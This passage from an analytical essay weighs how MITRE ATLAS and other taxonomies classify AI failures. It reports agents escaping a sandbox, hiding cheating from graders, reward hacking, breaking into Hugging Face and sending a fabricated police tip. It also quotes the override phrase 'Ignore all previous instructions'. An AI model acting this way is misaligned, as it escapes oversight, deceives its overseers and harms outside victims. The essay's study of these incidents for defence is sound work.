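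A model that invents a software package makes the same mistake whether or not anyone has registered the package's name. The invented package becomes part of an ATLAS technique only when an adversary exploits it, and a misgeneralized goal could enter ATLAS under the same condition.

The External Harms entry is about adversaries who abuse their access to a system, so it doesn't offer a way around this condition. Two of its sub-techniques have definitions that don't mention an adversary. MITRE defines Reputational Harm as a loss of public trust in an organization, with scandals as one example, and Societal Harm as harmful outcomes that reach the public or vulnerable groups. Taken alone, the definition of Reputational Harm would cover a product that failed as the CoinRun agent did and embarrassed its maker.

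MITRE explicitly defines Cost Harvesting as deliberate and intended to raise the victim's costs. One of its sub-techniques, Agentic Resource Consumption, describes adversaries who push an agent into a loop in which it keeps giving itself more work. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in 2026 also got caught in a loop, but by accident, so the incident isn't an example of Cost Harvesting, even if the logs look similar.

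### Would the mitigations help anyway?

MITRE chooses mitigations because they counter techniques, but nothing prevents them from helping with accidents too.

Cleaning the training data, which ATLAS recommends as a defence against poisoning, probably wouldn't have helped with CoinRun, because the training levels contained no bad examples to remove. Cleaning could even make things worse. Including a few levels with the coin elsewhere improved the agent, and an automatic filter that discards anything unusual might mistake those levels for tampering and delete them. Limiting how many queries each user can send, another ATLAS mitigation, wouldn't change what the agent had learned.

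Measures that contain damage are more useful. ATT&CK's mitigations include isolating applications, segmenting networks and keeping backups. Like SAFE-AI's limits on tools and permissions, these can reduce the harm from an agent with the wrong goal as well as from a hijacked one, but they don't correct the goal.

A security team that worked through ATLAS carefully might therefore reduce the harm from goal misgeneralization without having heard of it, but would be less likely to find the cause.

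### Why an attacker is different from chance

Whether anyone meant the harm matters even if the same defenses sometimes work against both deliberate and accidental harm. An attacker, unlike chance, looks for gaps and adapts to defenses, which affects how a team should estimate the risk, test the system and repair it.

Let p(s) be the probability that a situation s comes up in ordinary use, and let h(s) be the cost of the harm the system does in that situation. The expected cost of accidents per use is

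H = Σ p(s) × h(s), summed over every possible situation s.

A rare situation adds little to H even if the harm is serious. Suppose the beds are misleadingly arranged on one in 100,000 of the hospital robot's rounds, and each mistake costs $20,000 to fix. The average cost is 20 cents a round, which the hospital might reasonably accept.

An insurance fraudster can bring this situation about deliberately, so its rarity no longer protects the hospital. The risk now depends on whether anyone has a motive, knows about the flaw and can get into the ward. The hospital can estimate p(s) from its records of where the beds stood, but it can't use them to estimate the chance of fraud, which could change overnight if someone published the trick.

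A failure can also cause harm without giving anyone a reason to exploit it. For example, a robot that got stuck behind laundry carts could cause delays every day. A team that ranked risks only by how attractive they were to attackers would put this one near the bottom.

The probability of an accident can also be hard to estimate. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) recounts that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only the last prevented a detonation. Multiplying four small probabilities of failure would have given far too low an estimate of the risk, because a single accident defeated three of the mechanisms.

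Copies of an AI model can fail in the same way. MITRE points out that many systems rely on the same models and share their vulnerabilities. If the hospital used a second copy of the robot's model to check the first, both copies might choose the bed by the door.

The two kinds of risk also call for different tests. A red team succeeds when it finds one way to make a system fail, and it should keep trying after the owner adds a defense, because a real attacker would. Finding a failure shows that it is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen without an attacker. To test for accidents, testers need a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system, including changes to some conditions that stayed fixed during training. A team that ran only one kind of test could pass a robot that is unreliable in an unfamiliar ward or one that an attacker can fool.

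Goal misgeneralization differs from an attack most in how it is repaired. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares the defense of language models to an arms race. For 22 months, until July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could get OpenAI's leading models to disregard the instructions of whoever had set them up. OpenAI then introduced a defense, but people found other ways to exploit the same confusion between instructions and input. A new attack may need only new text, while a new defense can take a lot of work. The defender therefore has to make attacks harder or remove the underlying weakness. Newer models may resist these tricks, but the difference in effort is a reason to expect others.

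Varying the coin's position is a different sort of repair because nobody responds by looking for another feature of the levels to exploit. The agent may have learned other substitute goals, but fixing this one doesn't make them more likely to cause trouble.

The contrast is less sharp for specification gaming, because training is a search for whatever earns reward. If the designers close one loophole, further training may find another, much as an attacker would. Williams-King and colleagues compare reward hacking to a malicious network operator on the internet who announces false routes to divert other people's traffic. The security community uses cryptography to make false routes harder to forge and the culprit easier to identify. This approach is only partly helpful for AI, because a program can earn reward in an unintended way without forging anything, and identifying the program doesn't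 correct the reward. The comparison is still useful as a reason to check the results independently instead of trusting the score.

Sometimes a thorough repair protects against both accidents and attacks. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate that professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Users may never run into most of them, but any one might let an attacker in. NASA reportedly spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to bring the rate down to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the ordinary rate. NASA was presumably more worried about failed missions than about intruders, but having so few bugs also leaves an intruder very little to exploit. Developers have no comparable way to count the wrong goals in a model, so they can't yet get this kind of assurance.

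### Would different tactics help?

Part of the trouble might come from the layout ATLAS took from ATT&CK. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined ATLAS as it stood in August 2023. They thought its tactics might not be an intuitive way to describe the main threats to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

The tactics reflect the stages in which spies usually work when they break into a network, but someone with access to a public chatbot can try a prompt injection straight away. Ee and colleagues doubt, for example, that the people who corrupted Microsoft's Tay needed to establish "persistence" on the company's systems. They add that attacks on AI may become more elaborate, in which case these stages could fit better.

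Their other criticism is that ATLAS was mostly about what adversaries do to a model and had little about what they might do to the world with one. They propose covering both:

- **Effect on model:** methods of manipulating a model, under tactics that machine-learning engineers would recognize. Two new tactics would be Compromise Training Pipeline and Bypass Guardrails. MITRE could merge exploratory tactics such as Reconnaissance and Discovery, and rename Exfiltration as Model Theft.
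- **Effect on world:** methods of using a model to harm other people or systems. A tactic such as conducting a cyberattack campaign would include techniques like producing personalized phishing messages in bulk.

MITRE has moved toward the second idea. ATLAS now has entries for deepfake fraud and for phishing by language model, though the phishing entry is dated only twelve days after Ee and colleagues' report, so MITRE was probably already working on it. MITRE has done the opposite with tactics. The July 2026 file has four tactics with creation dates later than the report, all from ATT&CK: Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement.

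The proposal would probably make ATLAS a better catalogue of attacks, but it wouldn't create a place for the CoinRun agent. Compromise Training Pipeline doesn't fit, despite its name, because its definition involves an adversary who is trying to manipulate the model. Ee and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they think threat-based methods work poorly for harms that no particular malicious actor causes, such as mass unemployment and unreliable critical infrastructure. They think developers should start from a list of the safety activities an organization has to carry out, based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and use a catalogue of threats alongside it.

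They also caution against putting everything in one public catalogue. A detailed list of attacks on frontier models might help attackers, so they suggest restricting access to it. Goal misgeneralization makes it harder to decide whether to restrict access. Hospitals need to know that the robot goes to the bed by the door to keep patients safe, but a fraudster could use the same warning to work out which bed to move.

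A longer catalogue isn't necessarily more useful. In the 2020 survey of companies' use of ATT&CK, which Ee and colleagues cite, only 57 percent of respondents found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools, and 43 percent had difficulty matching the events they recorded to tactics and techniques. Those companies' security teams would get little from an entry for goal misgeneralization, because the main remedy is to retrain the model.

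### A weakness instead of a technique

Another MITRE list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), may suit goal misgeneralization better. It catalogues types of flaw in software and hardware. A classic example is a program that can write past the end of the memory set aside for a list and so change an unrelated value. A CWE entry describes what is wrong with the product, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

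Strom and colleagues already divide the work this way. They put SQL injection under a broader ATT&CK technique and suggest citing CWE and similar resources for the details of the flaw. MITRE could do the same for goal misgeneralization. CWE would describe the weakness, perhaps as "training does not distinguish the intended goal from an easier one", and ATLAS would describe how an adversary exploits it and link to the CWE entry. MITRE could then record the analyst's good answers about requirements, detection and mitigations in these entries.

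The fit is still imperfect because the flaw isn't in any one place. A reviewer can point to the line of code that writes past the end of a list, but the CoinRun levels contained no such error. The agent would have worked well as long as the coin stayed where it was, and it failed because later levels differed from the training levels. Every training set leaves many features fixed, so a loosely worded entry would apply to every trained model. MITRE would have to limit the entry to features that are likely to change in use, and deciding which those are requires knowledge of the particular hospital, road or office where the model will be used.

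The remedies are also less certain. Williams-King and colleagues note that programmers can avoid the whole class of memory errors by writing in a language designed to prevent them, such as Rust. No training method yet offers a similar guarantee about goals. Developers use CWE mainly to prevent security vulnerabilities, so a weakness that mostly causes harm by accident would be an unusual entry.

A description of the flaw would fit better in CWE than in ATLAS, but CWE isn't designed to record accidents. Accidents are easier to record in classifications that start from the harm or its cause.

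### Did ATLAS ever claim to cover this?

MITRE could fairly reply that it didn't set out to catalogue every AI risk. The first "A" in ATLAS stands for "Adversarial", so it is reasonable for the catalogue to leave out failures that involve no attacker. The narrow scope also helps security teams, who would have to search through much more material to find the attacks they can stop if ATLAS included every way AI can go wrong.

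Strom and colleagues are equally open about the scope of ATT&CK. They consider applying its method to a field with few or no known adversaries, and suggest that building control systems might be one. They think the result could be valid and useful but wouldn't be an ATT&CK model. Even then, they expect much of the content to come from theory and red teams, so they still have possible attacks in mind.

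This answers the charge that ATLAS is incomplete by its own standard. It doesn't address what happens when people use ATLAS for more than it was built to do, as SAFE-AI did when it matched biased data with poisoning.

The same problem affects investigations, because investigators often don't know at the start whether there was an attacker. If the hospital robot puts one patient's readings in another's record, the mistake looks the same whether a fraudster or a cleaner moved the beds. ATLAS gives the investigator a good list of attacks to rule out, but if a cleaner moved the beds, there is no attack to write up as an ATLAS case study.

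MITRE could fix part of this without changing any of ATLAS's tactics. Its incident-sharing scheme could accept reports marked "no adversary found", with a note of what made the failure possible, how staff noticed it and what would have prevented it. If an attacker later exploited the same fault, MITRE would already have most of the information it needed for an ATLAS entry.

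## Does it help to treat the AI system itself as the adversary?

The CoinRun agent has no place in ATLAS because every entry needs an adversary and nobody was attacking the agent. One way around this is to treat the agent itself as the adversary. Its objective was to go right, its technique was to run and jump past everything on the way, and it frustrated its designers' plans. MITRE could keep all sixteen tactics and change only the definition of an adversary to include any AI system that competently pursues an unwanted goal.

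Treating the AI system as the adversary helps little with CoinRun. An analyst could fill in the missing parts of the form, but the remedy would still be to move the coin. The idea is more attractive for an agent that can use a computer network, because such an agent may do many of the things an intruder does, and security teams have decades of practice at stopping those.

### Optimization without malice

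The best-known argument for thinking this way is Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In it, a computer security professional explains to a philanthropist why secure software is harder to write than software that merely doesn't crash. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the dialogue.

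She imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is then

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

Someone who understands the program and wants to break it may find a bad input even when testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe.

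The philanthropist concludes that the problem is a clever enemy. The professional replies that this is almost right, but that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A process that selects for particular outcomes pushes the program into states the programmers never imagined. A criminal can do this selecting, and so can training, which keeps whatever earns reward.

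This answers the objection that a program has no ill will toward anyone. If the hospital robot itself scored better when the beds were in a misleading order, and could move them, the rarity of that order would protect patients no better than if a fraudster were moving the beds.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the AI system a similar role in part of its scheme. The paper divides the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, into four areas. In misuse, a person gets the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developers didn't want. In mistakes, the system causes harm without realizing it. Structural risks come from many people, organizations and systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

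An attacker-centred taxonomy already covers misuse. If the AI system can be the attacker, the taxonomy could also cover misalignment, but it would still leave out mistakes and structural risks. It would probably leave out the CoinRun failure too. The agent had no representation of its designers' intention that it collect the coin, so its failure counts as a mistake under these definitions.

### The half of the advice that a catalogue can't give

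However, Yudkowsky's dialogue is a poor argument for putting AI agents into ATLAS, because most of it is about why lists of attacks aren't enough. He distinguishes *ordinary paranoia*, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from the *security mindset*, which means looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions.

His example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file in case somebody reads it. But the key is stored somewhere too, and hiding seven keys in seven places doesn't help much, because an intruder who can get at two of them has probably found a way to get at them all. It's better to store only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can calculate from the password but can't turn back into the password. The system then depends much less on keeping the file secret.

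ATLAS is a good tool for ordinary paranoia. Yudkowsky considers such paranoia necessary, and he doesn't object to extra lines of defense behind the main one. But he concludes that developers of advanced AI should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, so they shouldn't let a system look for harmful plans and rely on having blocked all of them.

Programmers know how to hash a password, but nobody knows how to build a capable agent that is certain not to look for harmful plans. Until someone does, developers may be able to do little more than block those plans one by one. That is a reason to keep lists of what agents have done, but a weaker one than readers might infer from the dialogue's title.

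### Is anyone working against the developer?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at around 5 percent, rejects the comparison with computer security altogether. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that when developers train a model to have good values, there is usually no intelligent opponent looking for holes in their method. A security defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But Pope would consider a training method that produces a model with acceptable values 99 percent of the time very close to a full solution, because the training process won't adapt to defeat it.

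He accepts that users act as adversaries when they try to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but says the model doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward this. He also concedes that a catastrophic failure of training would create a hostile intelligence. In his view, this future possibility doesn't make today's training a contest, and researchers should aim never to create such a system. Yudkowsky shares that aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

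Pope is right about CoinRun, but his argument is weaker for specification gaming, where training itself searches for loopholes. He proposes to remedy bad behavior by not rewarding it, and he admits that this isn't easy.

A 99 percent success rate also means something different for an agent than for a training method. Suppose each run of an agent independently has a 1 percent chance of crossing a limit. The chance that at least one of *n* runs crosses it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 runs and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. A company that runs thousands of agents should expect some breaches even from a model that nearly always stays within the limit.

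### The break-in at Hugging Face

A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, provides a real case to try this on. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release and that took most of the actions in the incident. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards. It ran the tests in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet.

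According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models, running as agents, began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. On 8 July some of them got past the controls and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's services and copied four private collections of code and some internal data. No human had directed them to do this. They were looking for ways to solve their test tasks, including finished solutions.

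ATLAS's tactics describe much of this well:

| Tactic | What the agents did | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Explored the systems around them | Good |
| Credential Access | Collected other people's account credentials | Good |
| Privilege Escalation | Gained administrator rights | Good |
| Lateral Movement | Went from one system to others | Good |
| Exfiltration | Copied private code | Good |
| Initial Access | Entered Hugging Face from outside | Good for Hugging Face, but OpenAI had itself put the agents into its own environment |
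| Command and Control | Shared finds and requests on a message board | Partial, as there was no one in command |
| Impact | Overloaded an internal OpenAI service in early July | Poor, as this was a side effect |
| AI Model Access | Nothing | None, as the agents were the model |

ATLAS best fits the middle of the attack, where it borrows most from ATT&CK. The intrusion at Hugging Face was into an ordinary network, and its defenders could have used ATT&CK to describe it. OpenAI similarly compares the agents' behavior to coordinated attacks by traditional intruders. The agents were in fact an adversary to the people whose systems they entered.

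The tactics are much less useful for explaining why it happened. An analyst who saw only the stolen code might reasonably suspect espionage or extortion. Learning that the agents were after test answers would correct that guess, but it wouldn't explain why they were willing to go so far to get them.

### What OpenAI found in the training

OpenAI reviewed the models' training and found that it had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it exactly, and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of more of its environment than it was supposed to, changed the time, and was rewarded again.

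This kind of cheating increased during the training runs that led to the incident. Out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding systems also increased in a run that contributed to the main model.

A faulty task can teach cheating very efficiently. Let *h* be the chance that an agent solves a task as intended, and *c* the chance that it earns the reward by cheating. Of all the rewarded attempts, the share that cheated is

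c / (c + h).

If *h* is 50 percent and *c* is 0.1 percent, about one rewarded attempt in 500 is a cheat. If a broken tool makes the intended solution impossible, *h* is zero, and every rewarded attempt is a cheat, however small *c* is. OpenAI acknowledges that when training on this scale, it has trouble making sure that agents can solve every task as intended.

The July test had a similar problem. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that rarely gives up will behave much the same way in either case.

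This was mostly specification gaming, or reward hacking, as OpenAI calls it, because the behavior earned a high reward in training.

The messages are closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they generalized from this to improvising their own channels. Rewarding cooperation through the official tool was reasonable, but in rare cases training then reinforced the improvised channels, so this part of the behavior also became a problem with the reward.

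Specification gaming also doesn't fully explain the last step, breaking into another company. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in training was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and a break-in goes well beyond that. The reward was faulty, but the agents also applied what they had learned to a more dangerous kind of case.

This is all OpenAI's account of its own failure, though it worked with the security company CrowdStrike and had two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently assess the agents' behavior. The claim that faulty rewards caused the cheating is also an inference. Cheating rose in training and then appeared in the test, as one would expect if the rewards were responsible. Training a similar model without the faulty rewards and giving it the same test would check this more directly.

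ATLAS has no good place to record any of this, even if the agents count as adversaries. A case study lists the steps of an attack, and the rewards came before the first step. The nearest technique is Training Data Poisoning, but using it here would mean treating OpenAI's engineers as the attackers.

### Did the agents mean it?

Calling something an adversary suggests that it intends harm, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI found that the models sometimes erased or tampered with their own outputs to hide from the grader how they had got an answer. They were quite explicit about this in their *chain of thought*, the text that such models write before acting. This would count as deceit in a person, but the models aimed it at automated graders, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

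The behavior also depended heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the test with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products, and the models' tendency to compromise systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Calling a model an adversary implies that it has a settled aim that will survive such changes, and an investigator who assumed this could miss an easy way to prevent much of the harm.

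The word "adversary" fits even less well for incidents Anthropic had in 2026. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. A model that attacks real systems in that situation may be doing just what the test required. It is more useful to ask who connected the machines and who should have checked.

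Many other failures involve no strategy. Naming an adversary doesn't clarify data drift or user error, two of the unintentional failures that Brennen lists. The proposal would improve ATLAS for agents that plan and act over many steps, but it would offer little to a hospital whose diagnostic software has gone out of date.

### Closing the gap and keeping the model

Another objection is that people who see the AI system as an adversary will focus on containing it and neglect the training that produced it. OpenAI's experience before the break-in supports both this objection and its opposite.

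On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. The staff on call traced it to a test of OpenAI's own agents and advised that there was no need to stop the test. They probably wouldn't have given that advice about an outside intruder. Treating the agents as adversaries at that point might have prevented the break-in in July.

But a week later OpenAI did respond as it would to an intruder. When it found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, it took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were reaching the internet again, and they soon found another flaw to exploit. The repair had closed one route, but the models still had the same tendencies and many of the tasks were still unsolved.

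OpenAI's plan after the incident covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so the company doesn't seem to think security alone is enough. Public discussion has leaned more toward controls. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports security experts' view that testing, familiar cybersecurity measures and policy choices can largely control the risks of language models. They may be right about how to limit the damage, but a developer would still need to know which rewards to change, and security measures can't provide that information.

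### Uninstructed action: the October 2026 definition

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published definitions that avoid the question of whether an AI system can be an adversary. The agencies were NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified systems. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

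The term "super intelligence" (SI) in the title comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, which tells executive agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". It covers the same technologies that federal law defines as AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The order applies to official communications and documents that aren't statutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so statutes still use "artificial intelligence". Searching federal documents for only one term will miss some that use the other.

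An event is an *SI control incident* if it meets three conditions:

- One or more AI agents took significant action.
- The action was *uninstructed*, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it.
- It compromised a policy, control or security measure, explicit or implicit, that the operator had imposed to limit the task or to keep humans in charge.

Frances Green, a lawyer, writes in the National Law Review that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. The agencies also define a *near-miss* as an event that fell short of a control incident but presented an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

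The three conditions don't require the agent to intend harm, have a goal or even know about the rule. The action doesn't have to involve hacking either. Green lists the agencies' other examples, which include making payments, messaging outsiders and using physical machinery without authorization. TechRadar mentions an event that seems to qualify, in which one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia and 72 days passed before anyone detected it. ATLAS's tactics would be of little use for that case, because nobody broke into anything.

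Applied to some other cases, the definition gives these results:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | No one directed it, and the agents got past OpenAI's controls |
| An instruction hidden in an email makes an agent send out private files | No | An adversary directed it |
| An accounting agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up a bill of $50,000 | Doubtful | No one directed it, but it may not have broken any limit |
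| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | No | It broke no limit |

The last two rows show the weaknesses of a definition based on limits. An agent with the wrong goal can do a good deal of harm while staying within its permissions. If an operator sets few limits, its agents have few to break, although the word "implicit" leaves room for argument about what the operator would obviously have forbidden.

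Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organization RAND, define loss of control differently in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They describe it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition doesn't exclude an AI that an adversary set off, but it does require consequences, whereas a control incident can end before anyone gets hurt.

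Treating the AI as the adversary would make the agencies' definition of a control incident too narrow. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the things that led its models away from their task. If one agent posts a request to get into a system and a second agent carries it out, calling the first agent an adversary means that an adversarial source directed the second. The second agent's action would then count as instructed, and part of the Hugging Face break-in would no longer be a control incident. The agencies are unlikely to want that, since their definition expressly allows for several agents. It makes more sense to read "adversarial source" as a person or something a person has planted, such as a hidden instruction, and not to count the agents in a control incident as adversaries.

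### Can an investigator tell the difference?

The exclusion of prompt injection is hard to apply because an agent that follows a hidden instruction and one that departs from its task unprompted may leave very similar records. In both cases, a program with valid permissions does something its operator didn't want.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably involved, and told Hugging Face. Before that, Hugging Face's staff had good reason to look for human intruders.

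Better records would help but may not be enough. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that ordinary network and account monitoring may miss prompt injections or unauthorized actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also pointed out that investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions.

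Suppose an agent leaks some files after reading a suspicious email. Investigators run it again 100 times without the email, and it leaks nothing. An agent that leaks files unprompted in one run out of 1,000 would still produce this result about 90 percent of the time, so the experiment can't rule out that the email was a coincidence.

If staff mistake a fault in the model for a prompt injection, they may block the sender and put the same model back into use. If they make the opposite mistake, they may spend weeks working on the model's training while the attacker tries again.

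A TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in the argument, and the higher figure is his own tally, but he is right that a company in Hugging Face's position needs to act before it knows the cause.

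The agencies wrote mainly for the laboratories, however, and the distinction matters to them because a laboratory, unlike the victim, can change how it trains a model. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) introduces the document from NIST, NSA and CISA as guidance on securing sandboxes, but the agencies address more than containment. As Green reports, they ask laboratories that voluntarily report an incident to concentrate on the unsanctioned action and its explanation, not just on which systems the agent compromised. They also want laboratories that recover from an incident during training to avoid reinforcing the behavior that led to it.

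A reasonable compromise would be to open every case with the cause marked as unknown, and to decide whether it was a control incident after someone has examined the agent's instructions, inputs and training. NIST is considering separate guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and for their misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If it goes ahead, this approach may become more important, because responders would otherwise have to choose between the two on the first day, when they know least about what happened.

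## How do taxonomies that do not start from an attacker classify the same failures?

An investigator who doesn't yet know whether anyone attacked a system needs categories that apply in both cases. Some taxonomies list attacks and accidents side by side. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Some security lists add an entry for AI agents that misbehave on their own.

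### Attacks and accidents in one document

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy Microsoft developed with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, came out a year before the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It sorts failures by whether an adversary caused them. A failure is intentional if an active adversary subverts the system for their own ends, and unintentional if the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" on its own.

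There are eleven intentional failures, including evasion, poisoning and model theft. The six unintentional ones are these:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from what the designers wanted | Programs that exploit loopholes in games |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase |
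| Distributional shift | The system can't adapt to conditions unlike those it knew | Agents that had learned to avoid lava fail when researchers move it slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that nobody altered | An image found by searching for the hardest cases |
| Common corruption | The system can't cope with everyday distortions | Fog in a picture, or a tilted camera |
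| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | Testers doctor a stop sign but forget that wind can knock one down |

Siva Kumar and colleagues analyze the attacks more fully, recording whether each one compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker needs to know, and whether it breaks the usual rules of access. Seven of the eleven attacks don't break those rules. For example, someone can copy a model by asking it questions, which any customer may do. This matters to lawyers because laws against hacking generally concern unauthorized access.

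The column on what each failure compromises has the same entry, "Safety of the system", for all six accidents, so it doesn't help anyone decide which accident to worry about.

The definition of an unintentional failure is also too narrow for the list, because it requires a formally correct result. That suits reward hacking, where the system does exactly what its designers rewarded. But the CoinRun agent earned nothing when it ran past the coin, so its result wasn't formally correct. Its failure belongs under distributional shift, because the new levels differed from the training levels. That heading covers both systems that lose their competence and systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, which need different fixes. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote two years before Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun study, so the omission is understandable. They called the taxonomy a living document,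 and adding a row would separate the two kinds of failure.

### What happened to the accidents

At least two of the five authors, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover, are also listed as contributors to Microsoft and MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the predecessor of ATLAS. Siva Kumar had a leading role. USENIX's speaker biography *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* credits him with founding the matrix, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* names him as a co-writer of the announcement. The people behind the matrix therefore knew about failures that involve no attacker and left them out.

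Blake Strom, first author on MITRE's design rules for ATT&CK, is also on the list, under Microsoft. The new matrix had similar rules. Microsoft and MITRE (2020) state that "Only known bad is listed in the Matrix" and that the matrix isn't a tool for ranking risks.

The narrowing had already begun inside Microsoft. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) published guidance for rating the severity of security flaws in AI systems. They organized it around Siva Kumar and colleagues' work, which they called an "Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Taxonomy", although six of its seventeen entries involve no adversary.

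This probably happened because Microsoft already had security processes that could use the attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the company changed its development process so that every team building a machine-learning system had a threat model, and gave its incident responders a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. They describe no equivalent for accidents. They also noticed that software developers and lawyers, when shown a machine-learning failure, tended to think of familiar attacks such as data theft. A list that covers both attacks and accidents can still end up as a list of attacks if only security staff have a use for it.

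### Microsoft's second attempt, for AI agents

Microsoft's red team returned to the combined design in April 2025 with a taxonomy for AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the team used *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and work out what would follow from each. This old reliability engineering technique doesn't require an attacker.

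Microsoft's announcement *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the taxonomy divides failures in two ways. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures often harm users or society. Each failure is also either novel, occurring only in agents, or an existing problem that agents make more likely or more serious.

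The line between security and safety therefore depends mainly on the effect, not anyone's intention, which makes some accidents easier to classify. One of Microsoft's examples of a safety failure is a system that gives some users worse service than others without being told to. The blog Ethical Psychology (2025), which summarizes the white paper for healthcare, mentions an agent that deletes critical data to meet a goal and one that ends a patient's care without approval. Neither failure needs an attacker, and a hospital could check for both before buying an agent.

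Microsoft's update of June 2026 went back toward attacks. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories:

- **Supply chain compromise:** a plugin or tool brings in hidden instructions.
- **Goal hijacking:** an adversary's instructions look like part of the task and redirect the agent.
- **Trust escalation between agents:** a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have.
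- **Visual attacks:** text or images on a screen carry instructions that people don't notice.
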